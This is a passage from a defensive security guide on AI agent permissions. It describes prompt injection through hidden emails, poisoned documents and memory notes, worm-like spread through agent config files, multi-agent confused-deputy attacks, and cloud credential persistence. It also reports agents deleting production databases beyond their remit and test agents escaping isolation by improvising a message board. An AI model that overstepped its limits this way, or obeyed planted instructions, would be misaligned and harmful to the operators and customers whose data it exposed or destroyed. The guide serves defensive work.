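Document search creates the same delay. An agent with a document store usually retrieves the passages that best match a question, so an attacker can write a document to match something employees are likely to ask. Suppose a customer sends Tarn a calibration guide containing a hidden instruction, and someone files it where the support agent looks for technical answers. Three weeks later, another customer asks about calibration, and the agent retrieves the instruction and replies strangely. An employee who investigates the reply will probably start with the second customer's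 ticket, although the instruction came from the first customer.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes Shadowleak, an experiment that used an e-mail with visually hidden instructions in a Gmail account connected to ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that reads many sources and writes a report. The instructions told the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing it. The researchers reported a 100% success rate in repeated controlled tests. They chose both the e-mail and the setting, so the result shows that the attack was reliable against that version of one product but is weak evidence about current models. The visit came from the provider's servers, so security software at the user's company might not have recorded it.

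Some agents save notes for later sessions, and these notes can carry an instruction from one customer's ticket to another's. For example, a hostile ticket might get Tarn's agent to save a note saying that all warranty replies should be copied to a certain address. That note can affect later tickets even after someone deletes the hostile one.

The support agent should therefore start each ticket without any memory of other customers. If it needs notes, each one should belong to a single customer, expire, and record the ticket it came from so that staff can find any that came from a malicious ticket. Tarn should keep outsiders' documents apart from its own manuals, and when it deletes an outsider's document, it also has to delete the copy in the search index. To test these measures, an engineer can plant a harmless instruction in one test customer's ticket and check whether it affects how the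 agent handles another test customer's ticket a week later.

### Deleted databases without an attacker

In 2025 an agent from Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a production database, a live one that a business depends on. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its database on 24 April 2026. The details of that loss come mainly from the company's founder, Jer Crane.

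The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. When it ran into a credential problem, it tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent used a token that was intended for a limited function but in practice gave broad access. Railway did not ask for confirmation. The volume held both the live data and its backups, so a single call deleted them all.

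Some of PocketOS's customers couldn't find the bookings of people who had come to collect a car, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. A three-month-old backup survived. Jacobs describes in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* how Crane helped customers rebuild later bookings from payment histories, calendars and e-mails.

The agent later wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, and most of the coverage quoted this. The statement is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can write a plausible but false explanation of its own actions. The token's broad permissions, the missing confirmation and the location of the backups are more useful to examine, since people can check and fix them. Crane also put more weight on these than on the model's decision.

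A newer model doesn't remove the risk. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data. Opus 5 is among the models that best resist prompt injection, but this incident didn't involve one. Tarn should tell its agents never to touch production, but giving them accounts without permission to delete is much more dependable.

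### A permission design for Tarn's support agent

The support agent needs to answer questions about one customer's orders at a time. Suppose it currently writes its own SQL queries, using an account that can read the records of all 200,000 customers.

The most important change is to replace the tables with a view, a stored query that works like a table but shows only selected rows and columns. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, it could look like this:

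```sql
CREATE VIEW current_customer_orders AS
SELECT order_no, product, status, delivery_note
FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = current_setting('app.customer_id')::int;
```

The agent's account may read this view and nothing else. The program that handles tickets sets the customer number before each session and clears it afterwards, so the model never sets it. If the program doesn't set a number, the query fails. The view also limits which text can reach the agent. A search could previously return delivery notes from any of the 200,000 customers, but now it can return only the current customer's.

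If the agent could write its own SQL, it could change the customer number and get around this view. Tarn should instead give it a few parameterised queries, which a developer writes in advance with gaps for values such as an order number. The database treats whatever the agent puts in a gap as a value, never as part of the command, which also prevents SQL injection. The customer number must not be one of the gaps, or a misled agent could request another customer's orders.

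A row limit helps if a developer later adds a query that bypasses the view. The limit has to apply to the whole ticket as well as to each query, because an agent that can fetch 50 records at a time can copy 200,000 records in 4,000 queries. If the agent can write its own SQL, even a strict limit is weak, because one query can pack thousands of records into a single row.

| What the agent's account allows | Customer records that one successful injection can reach |
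|---|---|
| Free SQL on all tables (before) | 200,000 |
| Fixed queries on all customers, 50 records per query | 200,000, after 4,000 queries |
| The same, with at most 100 records per ticket | 100 |
| Fixed queries on the view (after) | 1 |

An attacker could still copy the whole database with 2,000 successful tickets under the limit of 100 records per ticket, whereas the view allows an attacker who writes from their own address to reach only their own record.

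The last figure depends on identifying the customer correctly. Someone who forges a real customer's email address can still make the agent open that customer's record. Replies should therefore go only to the address on file, and the mail tool should have no recipient field for the model to fill in. This would also block the method that PipeLeak and ShareLeak used to send data out. Tarn should send replies as plain text so that they can't load images.

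A tool server usually holds the fixed queries, and it can have its own flaws, as Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases did. An attacker who got past the server could read other customers' data, but only the four columns in the view, and couldn't change anything.

The agent makes changes through a separate account, which can add a note to the current ticket and file a refund request but can't alter prices or e-mail addresses or delete anything. This lets Tarn cancel write access without stopping the agent's other work. A misled agent can still file a false request, because the same agent uses both accounts, so a person should confirm each refund. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* record that in August 2025 the company similarly began to require confirmation before its agents cancel orders, reset passwords or update contact details. Salesforce warned that its agents would ask for confirmation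 more often.

With this design, the support agent can no longer tell whether other customers have reported the same fault. Tarn can give it a table of known faults, written by staff, that contains no names or customer text. Hosted applications may not let Tarn create views, in which case Tarn has to use the application's own roles and field permissions. PromptArmor also points to a Salesforce setting that replaces sensitive data with placeholders before the model receives it.

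Tarn should keep its backups in a cloud account that none of its agents can reach, and restore one onto an empty server every month. The engineer should note how long the restore takes, whether all the tables are there and the date of the newest order. Backups don't help against a leak, but if the nightly ones work, Tarn would lose only about a day of orders in a deletion. PocketOS had to reconstruct three months of data.

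## Limiting what agents can do in cloud accounts

The token used to delete PocketOS's database gave access to a cloud account, where one credential may control servers, storage, backups and other people's permissions. Tarn's operations agent has similar access, because its deployment role can change or delete any live service (row 8 of the inventory). Some cloud roles also let their holders create credentials, so someone who steals a credential for such a role can create more.

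### Four ways to prove an identity

| Credential | Location | How long a thief can use it | What the audit log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static key | A configuration file, an environment variable or the pipeline's secret store | Until somebody cancels it | The key and the account that owns it |
| Delegated user token (OAuth) | With the program the user approved, often on another company's servers | Often about an hour, but a refresh token can renew it until somebody cancels that too | The user, and in some services the program |
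| Temporary role credential | The memory of the program that requested it | Until it expires, usually within hours | The role and a session name |
| Workload identity | No permanent location, because the platform issues a signed proof when a job runs | Minutes for the proof, plus the life of the temporary credential it is exchanged for | The role and the workload, such as a repository and branch |

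Static keys are the easiest credentials to set up, but they are also the most harmful if leaked. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes an intrusion, disclosed by Microsoft in November, in which the attacker used an AI agent. The agent searched public code, found an application's secret and signed in to Microsoft's cloud as that application. Five minutes after starting the search, it began copying data from a store of keys and passwords. Replacing keys every 90 days gives a company little protection against an attack this fast.

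Tool servers still depend heavily on static keys. Astrix's 2025 survey found that about half of the servers used them, and that 79% of API keys reached the server through environment variables, which are settings the operating system gives a program when it starts. This keeps the key out of the source code but doesn't protect it from a malicious package inside the server, since any code in the program can read the variable.

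Workload identity removes the need for a stored key. When a job in GitHub's pipeline needs access to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, GitHub signs a short statement identifying the job's repository, branch and workflow. AWS checks the signature and compares the statement with the role's trust policy, which defines who may use the role. If both checks pass, AWS issues a temporary credential, which lasts 15 minutes to an hour according to Robert's technical blog.

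The trust policy has to be narrow. In an example from Datadog Security Labs' *exploring github to aws keyless authentication flaws*, a policy accepts any job matching `repo:octo-org/octo-repo:*`. The asterisk matches every branch, including one an attacker has just created.

Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) reports that the security vendor Wiz recovered more than 13,500 branches from an attack called Gheist. The attacker had planted them using over 850 stolen accounts. AWS logs showed companies' workflows running on those branches and taking on cloud roles. Each time, GitHub's signed statement was genuine and correctly named the attacker's branch.

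Replacing long-lived keys with this method still leaves a route for credential theft, because a thief who can run a job can request a fresh credential. The security vendor Elastic therefore overstates the benefit in *AWS Credentials Used from GitHub Actions and Non-CI/CD Infrastructure*, which says the change removes that route entirely. Elastic also suggests accepting requests only from the network addresses of GitHub's build machines. This would stop someone who copies the proof to their own server, but not an attacker who runs a job on GitHub's machines.

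If Tarn's pipeline needs a cloud role, the trust policy should restrict the role to jobs in a protected deployment environment, where GitHub holds each job until a second person approves it. Restricting the role to the main branch is weaker, because an attacker with a stolen account may be able to write to that branch.

### Agents that act under somebody else's name

If the operations agent uses the IT manager's account and a live service is deleted, the audit log will show the manager's name whether the manager, the agent or someone who stole the credentials did it. Tarn also can't suspend the agent without locking the manager out during the emergency. A shared service account can have narrower rights than the manager's, but the log still won't show which of its users took an action.

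OAuth tokens can hide the actor too. In November 2026 the security vendor StepSecurity studied a series of pull requests that an attacker had opened with stolen tokens. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* reports that 173 of them came through tokens that GitHub had issued to the app of Fly.io, a hosting company, to act for its users. Each pull request showed the account's owner as its author, and only a field in GitHub's detailed record named the app. StepSecurity found no evidence of a breach at Fly.io and hadn't established how the attacker got the tokens.

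Names that the actor chooses are even less reliable. GitHub's *hardening repositories against credential theft* reports that attackers have labelled their commits `dependabot[bot]`, the name of GitHub's updating program, to make them look routine. An agent could likewise give its sessions false names, so at Tarn the service that issues credentials should set the session name.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

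Drift, an AI chat assistant sold by Salesloft, talks to visitors on its customers' websites and can pass what it learns to the customers' Salesforce systems. It held OAuth tokens for access to those systems. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in August 2025 that an attacker had used stolen Drift tokens between 8 and 18 August to export data from many companies' Salesforce systems. The attacker then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys. Google estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations.

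Salesloft later said that the attacker had access to its GitHub account from March to June. From there the attacker reached Drift's AWS environment and took customers' tokens. The attacker did not need to trick the chat assistant or break into a customer's network. Requiring a second factor at login would not have helped, because the customers had already logged in and approved Drift.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. This stopped further use of the tokens in Salesforce, but the attacker still had the exported records, including any cloud keys that employees had pasted into support cases. Google also found that the attacker had used tokens from Drift's e-mail integration, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

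A customer can't secure its supplier's servers, but it can limit what the supplier's token allows. For example, a chat assistant that creates sales leads doesn't need permission to export old support cases. Where an application permits it, Tarn should also accept a supplier's token only from that supplier's network addresses.

### From repositories into the cloud: wfx-loot

On 10 November 2026, an attacker began using thousands of stolen GitHub accounts to plant a program that steals credentials. The security vendor Aikido named the campaign wfx-loot, after the attacker's labels. The attacker used valid tokens and did not exploit a bug in GitHub's pipelines or manipulate any AI agents. The campaign matters for agents because coding agents often work in the same pipelines and hold the same kinds of token.

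The attack had three stages, according to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* and StepSecurity:

1. The attacker opened a harmless pull request titled "docs: dependency audit notes" to confirm that the stolen token could write to the repository.
2. Where the token's permissions and the repository's settings allowed it, the attacker added a script of about 1,500 lines to something the pipeline already ran, or created a new workflow for it.
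3. Once the script had started, the attacker reversed the change and deleted the record of the run, usually within a minute. Often the only trace was a missing number in the list of runs.

Headlines about tens of thousands of infected repositories count the first stage. The later stages reached far fewer.

| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Stolen accounts that opened test pull requests | 4,837 |
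| Repositories that received one | 61,764 |
| Those that the stolen account didn't own | 10,431 |
| Repositories with malicious changes | 8,093 |
| Repositories where the script ran and sent out credentials | 1,835 |

All the figures come from Aikido except the fourth, 8,093. *Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев* (2026) attributes that count to the vendor SafeDep, which looked only at the main branches of public projects. The last figure is from TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*. It rose while the attack continued, and Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* gave 1,970 confirmed runs. Even the later figure is a minimum, since outsiders can't see runs in private repositories.

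A company would worry most about the 10,431 repositories. An employee's token gives access to every project the employee can write to, so a token stolen through their hobby project can expose their employer's code.

The script collected the pipeline's secrets, cloud keys and server login keys. It also took tokens for AI services, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. A thief can use a stolen model key to run models at the owner's expense, and the provider's log will show the owner's account. Tarn should give each agent its own model key with a spending limit, so that it can cancel one key without stopping the other agents.

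The script then tried to use what it had found. TecnoAndroid's *GitHub, 4.837 account violati per rubare segreti e chiavi cloud* explains that the script could exchange a job's signed proof for temporary sessions at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On AWS, it could move from one role to others named in the repository, and create long-lived keys if it found a role with enough permissions. A company that had replaced all its static keys with workload identity was therefore still exposed.

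The counts don't show how many cloud accounts the attacker entered. The 1,835 repositories lost credentials, but whether the script could go further depended on what each credential allowed.

### Why replacing the keys did not end it

The usual response to a stolen key is to cancel it and issue another. The wfx script changed who could obtain credentials in future, so replacing the key might not be enough to end the intruder's access.

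On AWS, it rewrote a role's trust policy to accept any AWS account. If it did this to Tarn's deployment role and Tarn then replaced all its keys, the attacker could still log in to their own AWS account, ask to use Tarn's role and receive a new temporary credential. Replacing the keys wouldn't prevent this because the attacker doesn't need a stolen key.

On Microsoft's Azure, the script added a federated credential to an application. A federated credential is a rule that lets Azure accept signed proofs from an outside system, in this case workflows in the compromised repository. Anyone who could still run a workflow there could sign in to Azure without a password.

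The clean-up therefore has to include the rules as well as the keys, and the order matters. If Tarn issued new secrets first, an attacker who still had a cloud role might read them too. Tarn should:

1. Cancel the GitHub tokens and app approvals that the attacker used, and stop the affected workflows.
2. Compare every trust policy, federated credential and user key with a saved copy from before the attack, in every cloud account those workflows could reach, and remove what doesn't belong.
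3. End the sessions already running, because a temporary credential can outlast the rule that produced it.
4. Replace every secret the workflows could read.

Overlooking one credential can undo the rest of this work. In May 2026 the software company Grafana Labs quickly replaced many of its pipeline tokens after an earlier attack, but Help Net Security's *GitHub, Grafana Labs breaches traced back to TanStack supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that the attackers used one it had missed to get into its repositories. Grafana had wrongly judged one workflow to be unaffected. When Tarn can't tell whether a workflow ran the script, it should assume the workflow did.

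Tarn can prevent the lasting changes more easily than find them afterwards. Rewriting a trust policy requires permission to manage identities, which a role that deploys software rarely needs. Without that permission, the script could still have damaged whatever the stolen role controlled, but only until the session ended.

### Separate identities for agents

The obvious remedy for confused logs and excessive rights is to give each agent its own identity. In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence proposed a project on this in a concept paper and asked for comments. The center asked how organisations should identify agents, grant and withdraw their authority, and connect their actions to a responsible person, and which controls would limit the harm from prompt injection. NIST began a broader standards initiative for agents later that month.

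A concept paper sets no requirements, and Tarn doesn't have to wait for the result. The paper discusses existing standards such as OAuth, and cloud providers already let customers create a separate role for each program.

A more ambitious proposal is to issue a separate token for each task. When the head of development approves a release, an issuing service would create a token allowing the operations agent to deploy build 812 to the order service on that person's behalf for the next 15 minutes. OAuth's token exchange extension can record both the person and the program acting for them, so the log would name both. Someone who stole the token could at most deploy the approved build once.

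Tokens with narrow permissions take work to set up. Many services only recognise broad permissions such as "write", so the issuing service or another program has to enforce the narrower limit. The issuing service also becomes an attractive target, because whoever controls it can create any token.

The main objection to giving an agent a separate identity is that this doesn't stop a manipulated agent from doing damage. If text that an attacker planted in a web server's log leads the operations agent to delete the order service, the agent is a confused deputy with a valid credential, and the cloud provider will carry out the deletion if the agent's role allows it. A separate identity makes the investigation easier, but in this case only a role without permission to delete the service prevents the loss.

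A task token handles this better, because it can't be used to delete anything. It can still fail if the agent is manipulated before the approval, since the agent might then ask for a token to deploy the wrong build and a busy manager might approve it. As with any approval prompt, the approval page should get the details of the build, service and code changes from the company's systems, not from the agent.

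### A permission design for agent C

Even without its browser, C would hold the deployment role while reading logs that strangers can influence. Tarn should move the role from C to a small conventional program on another machine. C could then send this program only a build number and a service name. The program would check both against a list and ask a person for approval.

| Task | Who holds the permission | Limit | Approval |
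|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs and service status | C | Named logs only; no stored secrets or customer data | None |
| Deploy a release | Deployment program | One reviewed build on one named service; 15-minute session | The head of development, each time |
| Return to the previous release | Deployment program | The last approved build; once per release | None, but the program notifies the IT manager |
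| Delete a service or its data | IT manager | A personal login with a second factor | A second person |
| Change roles, keys or trust policies | Two named administrators | A separate account that no agent uses | The other administrator |

The third row is a compromise. Letting C reverse a bad release at night keeps customers' orders moving, but if C is misled, it could restore a build with a known flaw. The limit of one reversal stops C from doing this repeatedly, and the IT manager can mark a dangerous build as unavailable.

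C could also get around these limits, less visibly, through a service's role. Every live service runs under its own role, which any code in the service can use. If C could choose a service's role, it could attach an administrator's role to a trivial test service and deploy code there that creates new keys. The deployment program should therefore keep a fixed role for each service and offer no way to change it. Whoever reviews a release also has to consider what the service's role would let the new code do.

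Tarn should also use the account-wide limits that large cloud providers offer, which forbid certain actions whatever an account's roles allow. In the account with the live services, Tarn can let only the two administrators create long-lived keys or change trust policies or federated credentials. This would have blocked the lasting changes that wfx-loot attempted, even if somebody had given another role too many rights by mistake.

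The design slows releases and gives a small company one more program to maintain. If that is too much, Tarn can get most of the benefit from a deployment service with a manual approval step, which many cloud providers sell.

An engineer can test the result from C's machine, using C's credentials, by trying to create a key, edit a test role's trust policy, read a marked secret and delete an empty test database. The cloud provider should refuse all four requests, and the audit log should record each refusal under C's name. The engineer should then ask the deployment program to deploy an unapproved build, and to deploy an approved build to a service that isn't on its list. If either deployment succeeds, Tarn should take the role away from the program until someone fixes the check.

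## Securing messages and tasks passed between agents

An agent that lacks permission for an action can sometimes ask another agent to carry it out. Tarn's support agent (A) can't edit code, but it can ask the coding agent (B) to do it. Anyone who can influence A may therefore be able to use B's permissions, even if Tarn has carefully restricted each agent individually.

### How agents work together

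An orchestrator is an agent that splits a job into parts and gives them to helper agents, as Tarn's operations agent (C) does when it passes tasks to A and B. A helper usually recognises the orchestrator because the same program started both, or because the request carries an internal key. Often nobody has defined what the orchestrator may request, so it can ask for anything the helper can do. The helper's results need the same caution as the orchestrator's requests, because the helper may have copied them from a stranger's web page.

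Agents from different makers can communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google launched and the Linux Foundation now manages, according to IBM's *What are AI agent protocols?* An agent that accepts work publishes an agent card, a short description of itself, at the standard web address `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. A sample card in @IT's *MCP、A2A、UCP、AP2……乱立するAIプロトコル、どこでどう使うべき？* gives the name, description, skills, address and version of an agent that checks wholesale food prices. Another agent reads the card, sends a message, and gets back either a direct answer or a task with results attached.

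The card describes the receiver, so the receiver has to check a credential to identify the caller. Its developer also has to decide what each caller may request. The caller takes a risk too, because anyone can write a flattering card. PECB, a certification body, describes a malicious remote agent that manipulated a financial assistant over several turns. In one scenario the assistant revealed its chat history and settings, and in another it bought shares without the user's approval. In an ordinary chatbot, the user would not have seen any of the messages between the two agents.

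In *MCP vs A2A in 2026*, Dubach recommends adopting MCP first and adding A2A when work has to cross agents or organisations. Tarn's three agents have fixed addresses, so they don't need to discover other agents. But a company can end up delegating to outside agents without A2A. According to @IT's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから*, MCP co-creator David Soria Parra said in September that the protocol was gaining a way to hand long jobs to an agent behind a tool server. He also named authorisation as a priority for the next twelve months. Tarn's inventory should therefore record whether a tool server has an agent behind it.

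Agents can also communicate through a shared chat, file or forum. A shared file may not show who wrote each line, and a chat often shows only a display name. According to *Agents of Chaos — cyberpunk AI attackers*, a set of slides about agents on the chat service Discord, an attacker could impersonate an agent's owner by opening a new private channel under the owner's name. Shared spaces rarely have rules about what one member may ask of another, and some are unplanned. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents OpenAI meant to keep isolated in a July test had used an improvised message board.

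Two experiments suggest that other agents' messages can change what an agent does. Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* reports on coding agents that had to fix a bug and keep a login token secret. On a forum, 24 other agents offered help in return for the token and for running an installation script. Across 181 trials with nine models, the tested agents posted the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time. On an ordinary help forum the rates were 2% and 0%.

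Messages can influence an agent without making a request, and a filter that looks for commands would miss this kind of influence. Laurmaa, in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, describes a test by the security vendor Check Point in which an agent could finish its report only by opening a forbidden folder. When teammates on a shared board argued for breaking the rule, violations fell from 33% to between 9% and 17%. When eight teammates reversed their own position on the rule, violations rose to 98%, compared with 44% when none did. Check Point tested a single model and tuned the task so that the agent started out undecided, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

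### How a ticket becomes an instruction

Suppose a customer submits a ticket to Tarn saying that driver updates fail on their network. The customer also falsely claims that Tarn's developers have already approved turning off the updater's certificate check, which protects customers from fake updates.

| Hand-off | What the message contains | Who appears to be asking |
|---|---|---|
| Customer to A | Updates fail, and "your developers" have approved turning off the check | A stranger |
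| A to B | Updates fail. Approved fix: turn off the certificate check | Tarn's support agent |
| B to C | Release the updater fix that support requested | Tarn's coding agent |

A has summarised the ticket without obeying any hidden command, but the summary leaves out that the only evidence of the approval is the customer's word. B might refuse this request from a stranger, but it receives an authorised task from a fellow agent and can't read the ticket. By the time the request reaches C, it looks like routine work. The person who has to approve the merge and the release will also read that support requested the fix.

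Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025) describes how agents can act as confused deputies by making malicious data from other agents look trustworthy. It cites experiments by Triedman and colleagues, who hijacked several multi-agent systems and made them run malicious code. The attacks worked even when the individual agents had strong defences against injection, or when an agent explicitly recognised the prompt as unsafe. The experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so success rates may have fallen since. But a low attack success rate for one model reading one hostile text doesn't show that a chain of agents is equally safe.

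### AgentWorm

In *AgentWorm* (2026), Zhang, Wei and colleagues tested whether hostile instructions can spread from agent to agent without further help from the attacker. They ran several copies of OpenClaw on one computer, each with its own settings, and connected them only through a simulated chat. They infected one agent, which then had up to three attempts, of up to eight turns each, to persuade another agent to save the instructions in `AGENTS.md`, a file that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session.

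An attack counted as a success only if the target saved the instructions, carried out a test action after a restart and passed the instructions on when it answered a harmless message in a new channel. This happened in 63% of 2,250 trials. The rate ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5. Allowing up to three attempts instead of one raised the success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% to 78%.

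To see how far the instructions would travel, the researchers also ran 90 chains of up to five hops.

| What the infected agent sends | Success across five models | Average hops, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A link to a page with the instructions | 51% | 4.1 |
| A recommendation for a malicious skill | 82% | 4.8 |
| The instructions themselves | 55% | 3.0 |

The hop counts are probably inflated, because the chains appear to have used only MiniMax-M2.5, the study's default model and the easiest to infect. The 82% figure for the skill may also be inflated, because the researchers had installed the skill packages in advance. Instructions sent as plain messages faded because each model reworded them, and a "coordinator directive" could become a "peer suggestion". A hand-off can therefore weaken or strengthen a hostile instruction, but a link or a skill stays the same at every hop.

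The researchers then tested defences on four of the five models.

| Defence | Complete attack succeeded | Agent passed the instructions on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 76% |
| Written advice to be careful | 55% | Not reported |
| Advice to treat outside text as data, not instructions | 53% | Not reported |
| A written ban on changing its own settings for outsiders | 37% | Not reported |
| Only harmless shell commands allowed, or none | 0% | 70% |
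| Sandbox | 0% | 0% |

Blocking shell commands did not stop the agents from saving the instructions and sending them to others, because OpenClaw writes files through a separate tool. The middle column on its own therefore overstates this defence. The sandbox worked because any change to `AGENTS.md` disappeared with the temporary container. None of the 82 OpenClaw configuration files that the researchers could read on GitHub enabled the sandbox, although people who publish their configuration may not be typical users.

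Zhang and colleagues also projected an outbreak among 40,000 agents, each in contact with five others per cycle. Even if operators cleaned half of the infected agents every cycle, between 37% and 58% would remain infected, depending on the model. This projection is much weaker evidence than the trials because it assumes that agents mix evenly and that the laboratory success rates hold in real channels, where people may notice odd requests and other messages compete for the model's attention. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread and lower success rates outside the laboratory.

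The basic weakness seems to extend beyond OpenClaw. On Hermes Agent, a separately developed program, the attack succeeded in 57% of trials with MiniMax-M2.5, but only after the researchers rewrote the instructions to get past a scanner that blocked the originals every time. None of the models tested came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and all date from early 2026 or before. The results are therefore weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. They are more relevant to open-weight models, several of which still did badly in December's injection tests.

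Tarn has too few agents for an epidemic, but AgentWorm is another reason to stop agents from changing their own configuration files. A sandbox wouldn't stop the certificate ticket, and neither would this restriction, because A can pass the ticket to B within a single task without saving anything.

### Protocol pivoting

In October 2026 several outlets reported on attacks demonstrated by the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin. *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* lists systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, Weaviate, Rapid7, the French government's digital service and the US federal government. Mohiuddin calls the method protocol pivoting. The preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (24 May 2026) defines it as an attack that enters through one protocol, exploits the trust between protocols and gains abilities that only another protocol offers. For example,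 an agent might receive hostile text through an MCP tool and pass it on as an A2A task to a more powerful agent. Infobae's *El nuevo peligro de la IA* (2026) notes that such attacks are hard to detect because each agent may be doing what its developers designed it to do.

The most serious published flaw was in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases. The Toolbox followed website redirects without properly checking where they led, so an attacker who could influence one of its inputs could use it for server-side request forgery. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, lists the flaw as CVE-2026-14540, with a severity of 8 out of 10. Google fixed it in version 1.5.0 by restricting which network addresses the Toolbox may contact. A less severe flaw in Rapid7's Bulk Export tool server (CVE-2026-97228, severity 2.7) let an attacker insert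 data into a query. Rapid7 has fixed it.

Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec objects that protocol pivoting is essentially prompt injection. He is right about much of it, and one of the preprint's three scenarios is explicitly a chain of prompt injections. But another involves a malicious agent impersonating a genuine one, which is a failure to check identity, and the Toolbox flaw is an old kind of web vulnerability that Google fixed without changing a model.

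Both numbered flaws were mistakes in particular programs, so the cases don't establish a new kind of weakness or show that MCP itself is broken. Ars Technica nevertheless wrote in a headline, which The New Oil (2026) reposted, that MCP between agents "may be the riskiest protocol you've never heard of". Mohiuddin's work is useful because it points to the place where a request passes from one protocol to another, and where the developers on each side may assume that the other side has checked it.

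### What each control stops

**Signed messages** prove which agent sent a request and that nobody has altered it. Each agent needs its own key, and the signature should cover the recipient, the time and a message number, so that nobody can resend an old request. Giving A and B separate keys, instead of the one they share, would let C tell their requests apart. Separate keys would not help with the certificate ticket, because A did send that request and its signature would be valid.

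**Rights that shrink at each hand-off** stop an agent from gaining powers by delegating. If R₀ is the set of rights of whoever started the task, and Pₙ is what the nth agent in the chain may do, then that agent works with

Rₙ = Rₙ₋₁ ∩ Pₙ

The set can shrink but never grow. If the head of support starts the task and is allowed to file fault reports but not change code, B can't change code for that task either.

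This depends on who started the task. If the head of development tells the agents to work through the open tickets, R₀ includes changing code, and the customer's false claim can lead an agent to use that right. To prevent this, the rights also have to shrink when an agent reads outside text, much as they do with GitHub's integrity labels. HackerNoon's *your mcp agents cant prove who they are heres why thats dangerous* proposes that every request carry a list of the people and agents behind it. Each agent would add its name, and none could remove an entry. Tarn could add the ticket's author to such a list. A program outside the model has to maintain the list, or a misled agent could leave the customer out.

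Requiring rights to shrink with each delegation also blocks useful work, since an agent often delegates because the helper can do something it can't. Applied strictly, the rule would make most of A's requests to B pointless. When A lacks a right that the task requires, someone who has that right must approve the task, and B should then work only from the approved text.

**Fixed message formats** leave less room for instructions. A's message to B could contain only a ticket number, a product, a version and a fault chosen from a list. With no field for a proposed fix or an approval, the message could not carry the false approval. A misled agent can still pick the wrong fault, and any free-text field brings back much of the original problem. Developers often want such a field because the details of a fault rarely fit a list.

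**Checks at the receiver** compare a request with something the sender can't change. Antipov advises developers to treat other agents' messages as untrusted input and to require separate authorisation for sensitive actions. In the certificate ticket example, the program around B would look for the approval in the developers' own records and find none. Asking A to confirm wouldn't help, because A has the same false information.

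Companies can also put some of these checks in a gateway between the agents. Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026) describes Google's Agent Gateway, which handles MCP and A2A traffic. The gateway checks an agent's identity against a registry, enforces its permissions, blocks outbound connections unless a rule allows them, and screens requests for prompt injection. A manipulated agent would still pass the identity and permission checks if its request was within its permissions. The screening might catch an obvious injection, but it could miss a message like "Approved fix: turn off the certificate check", which resembles an ordinary work request.

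| Control | Outsider pretends to be A | A asks C for a release, which only B may do | A is genuine, but the ticket has misled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed messages | Stops it | Shows that A is asking, but doesn't refuse | Fails |
| Shrinking rights | Needs signatures to work | Stops it | Works only if the customer's text also reduces the rights |
| Fixed format | Fails if the outsider copies the format | Fails if the message is valid | Removes the false approval, but not a false fault report |
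| Check against separate records | Stops it if the request needs a record the outsider can't create | Stops it | Stops the false approval |

Tarn should give each agent its own key, have C reject every request from A, and turn A's messages to B into fault reports in the fixed format. A maintainer then reads each report beside the original ticket, sees that the approval came from the customer, and decides what B should do. This takes a few minutes per report, which is reasonable for a company that receives a handful a day, though a customer could still fool the maintainer by inventing a convincing fault. With hundreds of reports a day, the maintainer couldn't keep up, and Tarn would do better to let B investigate faults with read-only access and have a maintainer check only the code changes it proposes.

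## Finding the dangerous combinations and deciding what to cut first

Tarn now has more repairs than it can finish in a month, so it has to decide which come first. To do that, it has to consider the connections together, because connections that are acceptable separately can be dangerous in combination. It is reasonable for the support agent to read tickets, look up customers and send replies, but an agent that can do all three can also follow instructions in a stranger's ticket and e-mail other customers' records to an outside address.

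A combination of tools can be dangerous even when none of them is faulty. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes an agent that fetches a web page with hidden instructions, reads a file and sends out a web address. Each of these is a normal tool action, and both tool servers work correctly, but nothing ties the later actions to what the user asked for. Checking either server alone would not reveal this weakness.

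### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- a way to communicate externally that can carry the data out.

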